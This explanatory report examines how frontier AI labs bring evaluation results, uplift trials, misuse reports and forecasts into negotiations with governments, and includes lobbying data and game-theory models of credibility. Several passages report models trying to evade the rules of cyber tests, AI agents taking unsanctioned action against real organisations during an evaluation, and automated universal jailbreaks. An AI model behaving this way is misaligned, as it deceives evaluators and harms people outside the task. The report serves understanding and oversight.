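# How frontier AI labs bring technical risk evidence into political negotiation

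## What is technical risk evidence, and how does it reach governments?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Before these companies release a model, they usually test whether it could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and after release they watch for customers who try. Technical risk evidence consists of the test results, incident records, misuse reports and forecasts from this work, when someone offers them to show how dangerous or safe a model is.

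Governments want this evidence because they have to decide whether to regulate the models, use them or restrict their export. The labs hold most of it because they own the models and the logs of what customers do with them, and they employ many of the people who know how to design the tests. The labs also stand to gain or lose a lot of money from these decisions.

### Kinds of evidence

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. In April 2026 the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, published one in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model, made by Anthropic, solved 73% of expert-level puzzles that require finding and exploiting a software flaw. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also took over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The network had no defenders, and there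 was no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but that the tests could not show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

A score of this kind applies only to one version of a model and one testing budget. A few weeks later, UK AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the same model had finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Performance was still improving when the model reached the testers' computation limit, so the score is closer to a lower bound than an upper bound on what the model can do in that setting. Cheating can instead inflate a score, because an evaluator who counts passes without reading the transcripts may credit a model with a skill it did not use. The Decoder, a news site, reported that all five OpenAI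 and Anthropic models in another UK AISI study tried to get around the rules of its cyber tests, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs.

Researchers use uplift studies to measure how much a model improves a person's ability to do harm, beyond what other available tools allow. Exam-style tests don't measure this. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a researcher's post for the non-profit METR (2026), but nobody knew whether a beginner with such a model could do more in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 153 novices. For eight weeks, half of them worked with the internet alone and half with the internet and the leading models, on harmless tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence.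 The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

That result is good evidence against a very large effect on beginners in mid-2025, but only weak evidence against a modest one. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and a statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated a gain of about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

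Other study designs give very different numbers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it on biology problems done at a computer, with no laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) rightly cautions against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory work. An official who hears "four times better" from one visitor and "no difference" from the next may be hearing two accurate reports about different activities.

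Uplift results also go out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and notebooks from the laboratory trial. In one task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, but only 29 of them took a workable combination of DNA pieces and method to the bench, and 12 of those succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, including several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Poor lab technique explains only part of the null result, and a repeat with current models could well come out differently.

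Red-teaming of safeguards means deliberately trying to defeat the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Testers usually look for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that unlocks many kinds of forbidden answer at once. In December 2025 the UK government announced that every system UK AISI had tested was still open to some form of bypass, though protections were improving and its testers needed longer to find a universal jailbreak. A failed attempt shows only that a particular team did not get through in the time it had, so it is weaker evidence than a successful one, which proves that a vulnerability exists. Two months later AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which is a reason to treat any estimate of how long a system takes to break as provisional.

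Incident reports describe a specific failure after it has occurred. UK AISI wrote one about itself in 2026, after AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer) took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. One such event refutes a claim that models never do this, but it doesn't show how often they do. Measuring that requires running the situation many times. The institute did this in simulations and reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

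Only the labs can write most misuse reports, because only they see what their customers type. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group in northern Yemen used the Claude model to write guidance software for rockets. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out why. Cases like this show that people try to do harm with these products, but not how often. Anthropic wrote that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. It can also be hard to tell what a user intends. According to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, the company told The New York Times that research into a new vaccine can look a lot like work on a weapon, and that it had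 erred on the side of caution. Some of the people it stopped may have been doing legitimate science, and outsiders cannot tell which ones without the logs.

Forecasts cover what nobody has measured yet. Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, biology experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core sequence. Both figures, and the gap between them, were far too large. Forecasters can still use their judgement to connect a test result to a harm in the world, which a trial cannot do. Ministers want this kind of estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the forecasters would associate it with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

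### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), it tried to separate three terms that people in this field often use interchangeably. It defines information sharing as the continuing, usually voluntary exchange of findings among labs, researchers and governments before any particular accident. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to an authority after an event that meets a set definition. Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, mostly by the developer's own staff and often in a hurry.

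The distinction matters because each activity needs different rules. A lab that briefs an agency on early red-teaming results will speak less freely if the briefing can lead to a fine, so the Forum wants sharing kept separate from reporting duties. It also wants tight definitions of a reportable incident, with near-misses left to voluntary channels. The concern about candour is reasonable, and aviation and nuclear energy have faced similar problems. But it comes from the companies that would have to report, and the Forum's approach would let them decide whether to tell a government about a near-miss at all.

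California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires frontier labs to report certain incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. Labs must report within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or injury (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the state may pass them on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The public gets an anonymised annual summary, due to begin by January 2027 (Fisher Phillips).

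### The channels and the bodies at the other end

Five bodies receive much of the evidence:

- **Congress** writes federal law in the United States, and its committees hold hearings and can demand documents.
- **The White House** directs federal agencies and sets the administration's position on AI.
- **CAISI**, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, tests models and deals with labs on technical questions. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.
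- **UK AISI** does similar work for the British government, and in July 2026 it published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3.
- **The EU AI Office**, part of the European Commission, supervises makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. BISI, in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, dated the start of the Commission's enforcement powers to 2 August 2026.

The same finding can reach these bodies by several routes, and the route affects how far anyone can test it.

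| Channel | Who receives the evidence | Can anyone check it? | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public testimony | A committee of legislators | Members can question the witness and call others who disagree; the underlying data usually stay with the lab | Yes |
| Written comments | The agency or committee that asked for views | Readers can follow up public sources, but not internal results | Usually |
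| Closed or classified briefings | Selected officials, legislators and staff, with security clearance if the material is classified | Only the people in the room, if they have the expertise | No |
| Testing agreements | A government institute such as CAISI or UK AISI | Yes, the institute can run tests of its own | In part, if the institute publishes |
| Published reports | Anyone | Outsiders can repeat some tests on a released model; they cannot inspect private logs | Yes, apart from what the lab leaves out |
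| Private calls between executives and officials | One official or a few | Rarely, unless the official brings in a specialist | No, unless someone leaks or releases a record |

Testimony can come from a lab or from a group that represents several labs. Meserole (2026), the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 about the security risks of frontier models and the sharing system the Forum's members had set up. Published reports include the system card, in which a lab describes a model's tests and safeguards at release. SB 53 now requires transparency reports, and the law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that a developer may put the required information in its system card.

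Public evidence is not always easier to check than secret evidence. A testing agreement can keep nearly everything from the public and still give government scientists a chance to find that the lab is wrong. A claim made at a public hearing may go on the record even though nobody present can examine it. Private calls are the most secret channel and the hardest to check, but they are also the quickest way to reach someone who can make a decision.

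### Two jobs for the same people

Scientists expect one another to report results even when they are unwelcome, and to say how uncertain those results are. A negotiator's employer expects the negotiator to choose what to say and when, so as to win better terms. Neither job requires lying, but labs often ask the same people to do both, sometimes in the same meeting.

Some institutions keep presenting evidence separate from recommending policy. The International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write for governments, makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian government's page on the *International AI safety report 2026*. UK AISI was similarly cautious about its estimate of how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling. It had already revised the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 months when two new models exceeded both trends.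 The institute published the revision, said it was unclear whether a faster trend had begun, and listed what no one could infer from its data, including when AI would reach any particular level of danger.

A company with a product to release has more at stake in the answer. In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection described a small trial that tested whether its model Beam gave a novice more help in planning a biological weapon than Kimi K3 did. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and may not carry over to other pathogens. Reflection also chose the pathogen and the type of novice to provide "the most convincing evidence to the broadest set of stakeholders". Either an advocate or a scientist with the budget for only one trial might choose on that basis.

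Either side of a negotiation can use a trial's results, even if nobody designed the trial to persuade. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the laboratory trial of 153 novices and had one seat on its advisory board, but no authority over its design. A lobbyist who opposes new rules can truthfully cite the main result, that AI made no significant difference, while one who wants tighter controls can cite the 1.4-fold estimate or the finding that the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues reported all of these figures, along with the trial's low odds of detecting a moderate effect, but a witness with five minutes in front of a committee will probably cite only one.

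## Who speaks to governments for the labs?

The witness who chooses which risk figure to give a government may have helped run the tests, or may only have read about them in a briefing note. It depends on how the company has built its policy team, the staff who deal with governments. Some of those staff are researchers, some are registered lobbyists, and a few are both. OpenAI and Anthropic have the best-documented histories, which overlap because Jack Clark led policy at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic.

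### OpenAI

Clark came to AI policy from journalism. He had covered supercomputers and neural networks for publications including The Register and BusinessWeek, according to *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a profile on a website of the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. In April 2018 he testified before a House subcommittee as OpenAI's Strategy and Communications Director. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) concentrated on ethics, jobs, and measuring and forecasting AI progress. In June 2019, four months after OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 text model for fear of misuse, he testified before the House science committee as Policy Director (Clark, 2019, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*).

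Miles Brundage joined the same policy team in 2018 as a research scientist and later became Head of Policy Research. He had a doctorate in the social study of science and technology and had worked at the US Department of Energy. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage credits the teams he led with starting OpenAI's external red-teaming programme and driving its first several system cards. The same teams published research on how governments should regulate frontier models. So at this stage a single group produced much of OpenAI's risk evidence and also worked out how governments should respond to it.

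OpenAI then hired people with experience in government and campaigns, as Meyer (2024) describes in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. Anna Makanju, a national security official in the Obama administration who had since held policy jobs at Facebook and SpaceX's Starlink, led the company's first outreach to officials in Washington and abroad. By October 2024 she was vice president of global impact. Chris Lehane, a political operative who had worked in policy and communications at Airbnb, became vice president of global affairs. Ronnie Chatterji, a former chief economist at the Commerce Department, joined as chief economist.

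Over the same period Brundage's job got narrower. He had first developed safety tests and studied the governance of current systems. By 2024 he was Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness and worked only on preparations for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match or exceed people at most tasks. On 23 October 2024 he announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was closing the AGI Readiness team. The team's economists went to work under Chatterji, and the rest of its staff went to other teams. Some projects were to pass to a new Mission Alignment team. OpenAI later closed that team too and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

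Meyer speculates that losing the economists finally led Brundage to leave. Brundage's own reasons were that he wanted to be less biased and that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much". He also wrote that some limits were reasonable in a company and that he had helped to draft OpenAI's own. That concession makes his complaint more credible, though it is still one person's account of his own departure. OpenAI kept testing its models after the team closed, and a year later it still had a red-teaming programme, but that programme was closer to its technical staff than to the people who dealt with governments.

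The economists' move caused more trouble. In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research with unwelcome findings about AI's economic effects, such as job losses, and that at least two members of the team had left. One was Tom Cunningham, who resigned in September 2025. In a farewell message he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI denied the accusation. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji answered to Lehane, who was by then chief global affairs officer.

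WIRED relied largely on unnamed sources, and outsiders can't read the papers that OpenAI allegedly held back, so it is hard to judge how much the public missed. The reporting line is a stronger reason for concern, because one executive was responsible both for OpenAI's standing with governments and for the economists whose results could damage it. Under Chatterji, the team had recently published an estimate that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That estimate may be sound, but a legislator who hears it would still want to know whether the same team had less favorable results that were unpublished.

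### Anthropic

Clark co-founded Anthropic in 2021 with other former OpenAI employees and ran its policy work for about five years. In June 2025 he testified before the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party as Anthropic's Head of Policy (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). He argued that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning would not be enough unless it also got safety right.

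Clark also oversaw researchers who tested models for dangerous abilities, which is unusual for a head of policy. *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) describes the Frontier Red Team as about 15 people who studied how Anthropic's models might be misused in biology, cyberattacks and autonomous systems, with a focus on national security. Anthropic's other safety and security teams, including the one that works on Claude's safeguards, reported to its technical leaders. Clark called placing the red team under policy a "very intentional decision", because he wanted it to produce evidence for public debate as well as for the company. The team's leader, Logan Graham, said he knew of no other team with an explicit duty to find such risks quickly and tell the world about them.

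Anthropic used the red team's results to help decide how strictly to protect its models, and because of them it released Claude Opus 4 under tighter security and stronger filters than any of its earlier models. The results also informed what Anthropic told the government. In its submissions to the White House, the company predicted "really powerful systems by late 2026 or early 2027", and Clark told Goldman that the prediction came directly from the kinds of tests the red team was running. He trusted the rising scores because the tests had never been published, so no model could have learned the answers in training. This gave the company good reason for confidence, but it also meant that officials who read the submissions could not examine the tests behind the prediction.

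Anthropic changed this structure on 11 March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks*. It moved the Frontier Red Team, its economists and a team that studies how people use AI into a new Anthropic Institute. The institute began with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Clark left the policy job to lead it as Head of Public Benefit. Sarah Heck became Head of Public Policy, in charge of a separate and growing team. She had worked at the payments company Stripe and on the White House National Security Council.

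The red team is therefore no longer part of the policy staff, though it still works for the man who used to lead them. According to Anthropic's announcement, the institute is to report "candidly" on what the company learns from building its models, while Public Policy works on subjects where Anthropic "has defined priorities and perspectives", which include export controls, model transparency and protecting households from higher energy bills. This division makes sense in principle, but it would be tested if a result from the institute weakened one of Public Policy's positions, for instance by showing that a danger Anthropic had warned Congress about was smaller than the company thought. If the institute published such a finding promptly and prominently, officials would have a good reason to trust its more alarming results.

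### Google DeepMind and the larger companies

Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, had a large lobbying operation long before frontier models existed. DeepMind runs its own safety evaluations, and its red-teamers sit near its researchers, as Goldman noted when comparing it with Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Alphabet had 88 federal lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than a quarter of the 307 who worked for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI.

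These counts don't show how many of the 88 work on DeepMind's models, or how they share that work with DeepMind's own policy staff. The rest of Google's agenda is easier to see. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) lists AI, content moderation, digital taxes, trade, privacy and online safety among the subjects on which the biggest technology companies lobby. A lobbyist covering all of these has to decide how much of a half-hour meeting to give to a biosecurity evaluation and how much to a digital tax. Anthropic's lobbyists also have competing subjects, but far fewer.

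Meta and Microsoft also lobby on many subjects besides AI. Meta had 86 lobbyists, close to Alphabet's 88. David Evan Harris, who used to work on Meta's responsible AI team, told senators in September 2024 that the chief executives of leading AI developers call for regulation in public while technology lobbyists try to kill or weaken the bills (*Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety*). He was one of four witnesses at the hearing, who also included former staff of Google and OpenAI (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Harris was speaking about the industry as a whole, and by then he was a policy adviser with his own views on what Congress should pass. Still, he pointed to a real difficulty for officials, who may hear one position from a company's chief executive and another from its lobbyist, and have to guess which one the company will act on.

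Much less is public about xAI and the Chinese developers. The campaign group Tech Oversight Project lists $190,000 of federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 by X, the social network in the same corporate group as xAI. It lists $1.6 million for the same quarter by ByteDance, which develops AI models in China but is better known in Washington for TikTok. These totals give little indication of whether or how either corporate group presents risk evidence.

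### Three ways to build a policy team

When researchers brief officials themselves, officials can put follow-up questions to someone who knows how the test worked. Someone who worked on the laboratory trial of novices could explain immediately how far to trust its 1.4-fold estimate, while a lobbyist might have to promise a written answer. The main advantage of this arrangement is accuracy. Early OpenAI came fairly close to having researchers brief officials, although its best-known spokesman was a former journalist.

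Researchers are slower, though. They have other work, they may need permission to publish, and they usually don't know which staff member is drafting a bill this week. They are also less independent than they may look, because the company pays them. Brundage wrote that he had tried to be impartial but was sure there had been some bias, and that people were right to question policy ideas from industry because of the money at stake. He expected officials to take his warnings about the pace of AI more seriously once he was outside the company, since they often treat such warnings from employees as hype.

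Lobbyists can deliver researchers' results much faster because they are in Washington all year, know the offices, and can get a finding to the right person before a vote. Anthropic, by contrast, did not plan to open an office there until spring 2026. But accuracy suffers, because a result passes through several people on its way to the official, and each has a reason to shorten it. They usually cut the qualifications first. Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics, found in federal filings that 30 of the six companies' lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026 came from firms that represented at least two of the companies. Someone who works for competing labs will find it hard to explain why one lab's safeguards are weaker than another's.

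This design can protect researchers' independence. If the people who run the tests report to a chief scientist and never meet a legislator, nobody needs to ask them for a convenient result. The lobbyists will still choose which results to pass on, but the full set exists, and a government institute or a determined committee can ask for it. The structure offers some of this protection at DeepMind and OpenAI, where the red teams are closer to research in the organization, but none if the research itself reports to the head of government relations, as OpenAI's economic research did.

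A mixed team has researchers and policy staff under one manager. Anthropic had one until March 2026, and it produced accurate material quickly because the people who ran a test worked alongside the people who knew which agency would care about it. The team worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test whether Claude would give away sensitive nuclear information, and found that it did not. The team and the agency then built a tool that flags worrying conversations about nuclear topics. A lobbyist probably could not have arranged this work alone, and many researchers would not have known whom to call.

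A mixed team loses some independence. Jen Weedon, who researches red-teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that putting the red team under the head of policy probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington but also showed how "security and safety talk doubles as strategy". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went further and accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of using safety to frighten lawmakers into rules that would hurt his rivals. Amodei called this "an outrageous lie". The team's placement doesn't settle the dispute, because a company could make the same choice whether it was sincere or cynical about safety.

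The chart does help predict the direction of any bias. Anthropic's policy staff argued for attention to catastrophic risk, so they could use an alarming result from the red team but not a dull one. OpenAI's global affairs staff wanted governments to welcome AI, so good economic news was more useful to them than forecasts of job losses. Managers can act on such preferences by funding studies that are likely to help and releasing inconvenient ones late, without a press release. Anthropic had one real check on exaggerating danger, because the tests that impressed officials could also oblige the company to restrict its own product, as happened with Claude Opus 4. Exaggeration would therefore have made trouble for the sales staff. No one has described a similar check on good news from OpenAI's economists.

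Of these arrangements, the one Anthropic adopted in 2026 looks the most promising for an official who wants evidence as well as advocacy. It keeps researchers who speak in public but gives them a different boss from the lobbyists. It will be slower than the old mixed team if the two groups keep their distance, and executives can reverse it at any time. Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told Goldman in 2025 that the real test is whether the company will put business second when its own policy team raises a national security concern, and that the leaders who face that choice may not be the ones who built the team.

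### Lobbying money and what the filings omit

US law requires companies to disclose their quarterly spending on federal lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic spent little until recently. OpenAI had three federal lobbyists in 2023 and 18 in 2024, according to a newsletter from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics. The Washington Examiner reported in *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* that Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying.

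Lobbying figures for the first quarter of 2026 allow a comparison across the main companies. The labs' figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Nvidia's from the Tech Oversight Project, and those for the other three companies from Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives the 2025 totals.

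| Company | January to March 2026 | For scale |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $26.29 million in 2025, the most of any company in any industry |
| Alphabet | $4.1 million | $13.10 million in 2025 |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | $9.36 million in 2025 |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $210,000 in 2023 |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $4.9 million in 2025 |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | 3 lobbyists in 2023, 18 in 2024 |

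In the following quarter, Anthropic's spending rose to $1.97 million and OpenAI's to $1.2 million, a record combined total of $3.17 million, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first half of the year, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly double. The labs are catching up quickly with the larger technology companies, but they started far behind. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises the Financial Times. Meta's spending has also levelled off. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts it at $5.9 million for the third quarter of 2026, against $5.8 million in the same quarter of 2025.

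The most recent lobbying figure for the labs combines OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that the three spent about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. This figure can't be added directly to the earlier series, because the two counts must include different things. A 23% rise to $7.5 million implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Stan's separate figures for the three companies add up to about $4.4 million. The growth rates are probably safer to quote than the totals, since each compares like with like.

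Lobbying filings give limited information, even when the spending totals are clear. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Anthropic's second-quarter disclosures named export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards as topics, and listed contacts with both chambers of Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department. They did not record what the lobbyists said or whether they brought any test results. Spending totals also don't show whether a company lobbied for more or less regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that all of the money was on the side of no regulation, but the organisation's article notes that some of these companies favour more oversight.

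The filings also omit many of the people who present risk evidence to governments. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, the federal law that requires these reports, testimony to a congressional committee does not count as a lobbying contact, and an employee who spends less than a fifth of their time lobbying does not have to register. A red-teamer who briefs a committee's staff once a quarter may therefore never be listed as a lobbyist. The published numbers probably understate the effort of a company like Anthropic, which has sent researchers to make its case, more than that of a company that relies on professional lobbyists.

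Federal lobbying totals exclude spending on state governments, which appears in separate records. Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, while the state's legislators were considering rules for AI (Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025)). Federal totals also exclude lobbying in London and Brussels, as well as election spending, which is far larger. AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms (Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026)). Lobbying firms reported a record of almost $130 million in income from AI-related federal work in 2025 (Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*). That income came from clients of every kind, including many that have never trained a model.

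### Former officials on the payroll

Many of the people in these histories worked for a government first. Makanju and Heck came from national security jobs, Chatterji had advised both the Obama and Biden White Houses, and Lehane had worked for President Clinton. Some technical staff had also worked for governments. Graham spent two years advising the British prime minister on science and technology before he helped found the Frontier Red Team in 2022. *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, an early Anthropic document, mentioned that a former UK government official led the company's red-teaming of frontier threats. Keane Lucas, who presented the team's work at a hacker convention in 2025, had been a captain in the US Air Force. In July 2025 Anthropic set up an advisory council on national security that included former senators and senior Defense Department officials.

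Companies hire such people partly for their contacts. Michael Beckel of Issue One told Fortune that companies in every sector want friends in Washington who will listen to them. Former officials also know what a researcher would take years to learn, such as which office can act on a finding and how much detail its staff can absorb. Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department staffer who became a defence technology executive, told Goldman that companies with a reputation for safety and openness help shape the rules and gain access to the most important government work. These are informed opinions, and they don't show that a particular hire gained a company access to government.

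Anthropic had the former officials, the advisory council and a fast-growing lobbying budget, and it still clashed with the Trump administration, which suggests that such access has limits. Contacts from one administration may be of little use under the next, and officials who agree to a meeting don't have to agree with the lab. The hiring also hurts governments, because labs would like to employ the officials who understand model evaluations well enough to question their results, and each one who leaves makes it harder for the office to check the evidence that later visitors bring.

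## Why should an official believe a lab's evidence, and when do officials act on it?

An official who can't rerun a lab's tests can still ask what the lab wants, and whether it would have given the same report if the results had come out differently. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, and for simple cases they can calculate exactly how much of an interested party's advice to believe. Political scientists have separately studied what legislators and regulators actually do with evidence, using field experiments, surveys and large collections of documents. Few of those studies focus on frontier labs, so their results need some adapting to apply here.

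### Advice that nobody can check

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a well-informed sender who advises a receiver with somewhat different aims. Economists call this cheap talk because the sender gives up nothing by talking and the receiver can't verify the message. *Cheap talk and strategic communication*, an introduction to the model, gives the example of a financial adviser who always wants the client to invest more than is good for the client.

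Suppose the adviser is a lab, and its model's risk is a number from 0 to 1. The lab knows the number, but the official knows only that every value is equally likely. The official chooses how strongly to respond, also from 0 to 1, and wants the response to equal the risk. The lab wants a response 0.05 higher than the risk. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wants, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

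If the official took the lab's reports at face value, a lab that measured 0.40 would report 0.45 and get exactly the response it wanted. An official who expected this would subtract 0.05, the lab would then add 0.10, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. Broad categories can remain informative, because a lab that exaggerates by a whole category may get a much stronger response than it wants.

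Two conditions determine the ranges. First, the official's best response to learning that the risk lies in a range is the midpoint of that range. Second, a lab whose risk falls exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise labs near the boundary would misreport. The lab's ideal response at the boundary, which is the boundary plus 0.05, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. This requires each range to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.2. Three ranges of width *w*, *w* + 0.2 and *w* + 0.4 fill the scale, which is 1 unit long, when *w* is about 0.133. Four ranges would need more than 1.2 units, so at most three messages are credible.

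| Message | Lab wants a response 0.05 stronger | Lab wants a response 0.05 weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0 to 0.133; official responds at 0.067 | 0 to 0.533; official responds at 0.267 |
| Middle risk | 0.133 to 0.467; official responds at 0.300 | 0.533 to 0.867; official responds at 0.700 |
| High risk | 0.467 to 1; official responds at 0.733 | 0.867 to 1; official responds at 0.933 |

A lab that wants a stronger response therefore describes low risks more precisely than high ones. The official can believe the lab when it says a risk is low, because the lab has no reason to understate a danger. But its most serious warning covers more than half the scale, so the official responds at 0.733 whether the problem is moderate or catastrophic. The pattern is reversed for a lab that wants a weaker response. If this is right, Anthropic's policy staff, who had more use for alarming test results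 than for dull ones, would have been most informative when they told an official that a danger was small.

Even three crude messages cut the official's expected loss by about 81%, from 0.083 to 0.016. The lab's temptation to exaggerate also hurts the lab itself. Its expected loss is 0.018, but would be 0.0025 if the official could trust it to report the exact number. A biased lab would therefore be better off if it could commit, before seeing its results, to reporting them truthfully, which gives it a selfish reason to let a government institute run the tests.

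Credibility falls quickly as the two sides' aims diverge. A bias of 0.02 allows five messages and a bias of 0.1 allows two. At 0.25 or more nothing gets through, and the official does best to respond at 0.5 whatever the lab says. The bias depends on the official as well as the lab, so the same briefing can carry real information in one office and none in the next. These counts are also upper limits. There is always another equilibrium in which the official ignores every message and the lab, knowing this, doesn't bother to choose its words carefully. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such categories exist, but the theorem is correct and they supplied a valid proof.)

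An official may believe a lab's comparison of two risks even when its claim about either one alone isn't credible. Chakraborty and Harbaugh studied strongly biased experts who advise on several issues at once. A lab that always wants more action on every risk can't credibly say that its model's cyber risk is high. But it may be able to say credibly that the cyber risk is more urgent than the biological one, because ranking one higher means ranking the other lower. This works only if the official has no reason, such as the lab selling security products, to think the lab would favor action on cyber risk anyway.

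The model assumes that the official knows which way the lab is biased and by how much, but real officials often don't. It also leaves out reputation, although labs return to the same committees year after year and officials can later discover that they were misled. The model's exact boundaries aren't worth applying, but its advice to be more sceptical of claims that support what the lab wants seems sound.

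Even occasional checking does some good. *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information* (Rasmusen, 1993) models a politician who can spend resources to investigate a lobbyist's claims. If politicians never investigate, the lobbyist has no reason to be truthful, and if they always do, they don't need the lobbyist. In between, they investigate some of the time, and some of what they hear is false. An office that has lost its only specialist in model evaluations will find it harder to investigate and should expect worse information as a result.

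### Results that a lab can prove

Some evidence is hard to fake. A lab can give an official the transcript of its model taking control of a test network, or let the official watch it happen. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by Navin Kartik, distinguishes models of cheap talk from models in which the informed side can hide evidence but can't forge it, a tradition that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981.

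Milgrom's argument implies that labs will disclose even unfavorable results. Suppose, on the same risk scale, that each lab wants the weakest response it can get. If every lab stayed silent, the official would assume an average risk of 0.5, so any lab with a result below 0.5 would do better to prove it. The remaining silent labs would then have an average risk of 0.75, so those with results between 0.5 and 0.75 would come forward too. The process continues until only the worst result is left, and the official can treat silence as proof of it. This doesn't require a disclosure law, as long as the official is suspicious and knows that the lab has a result.

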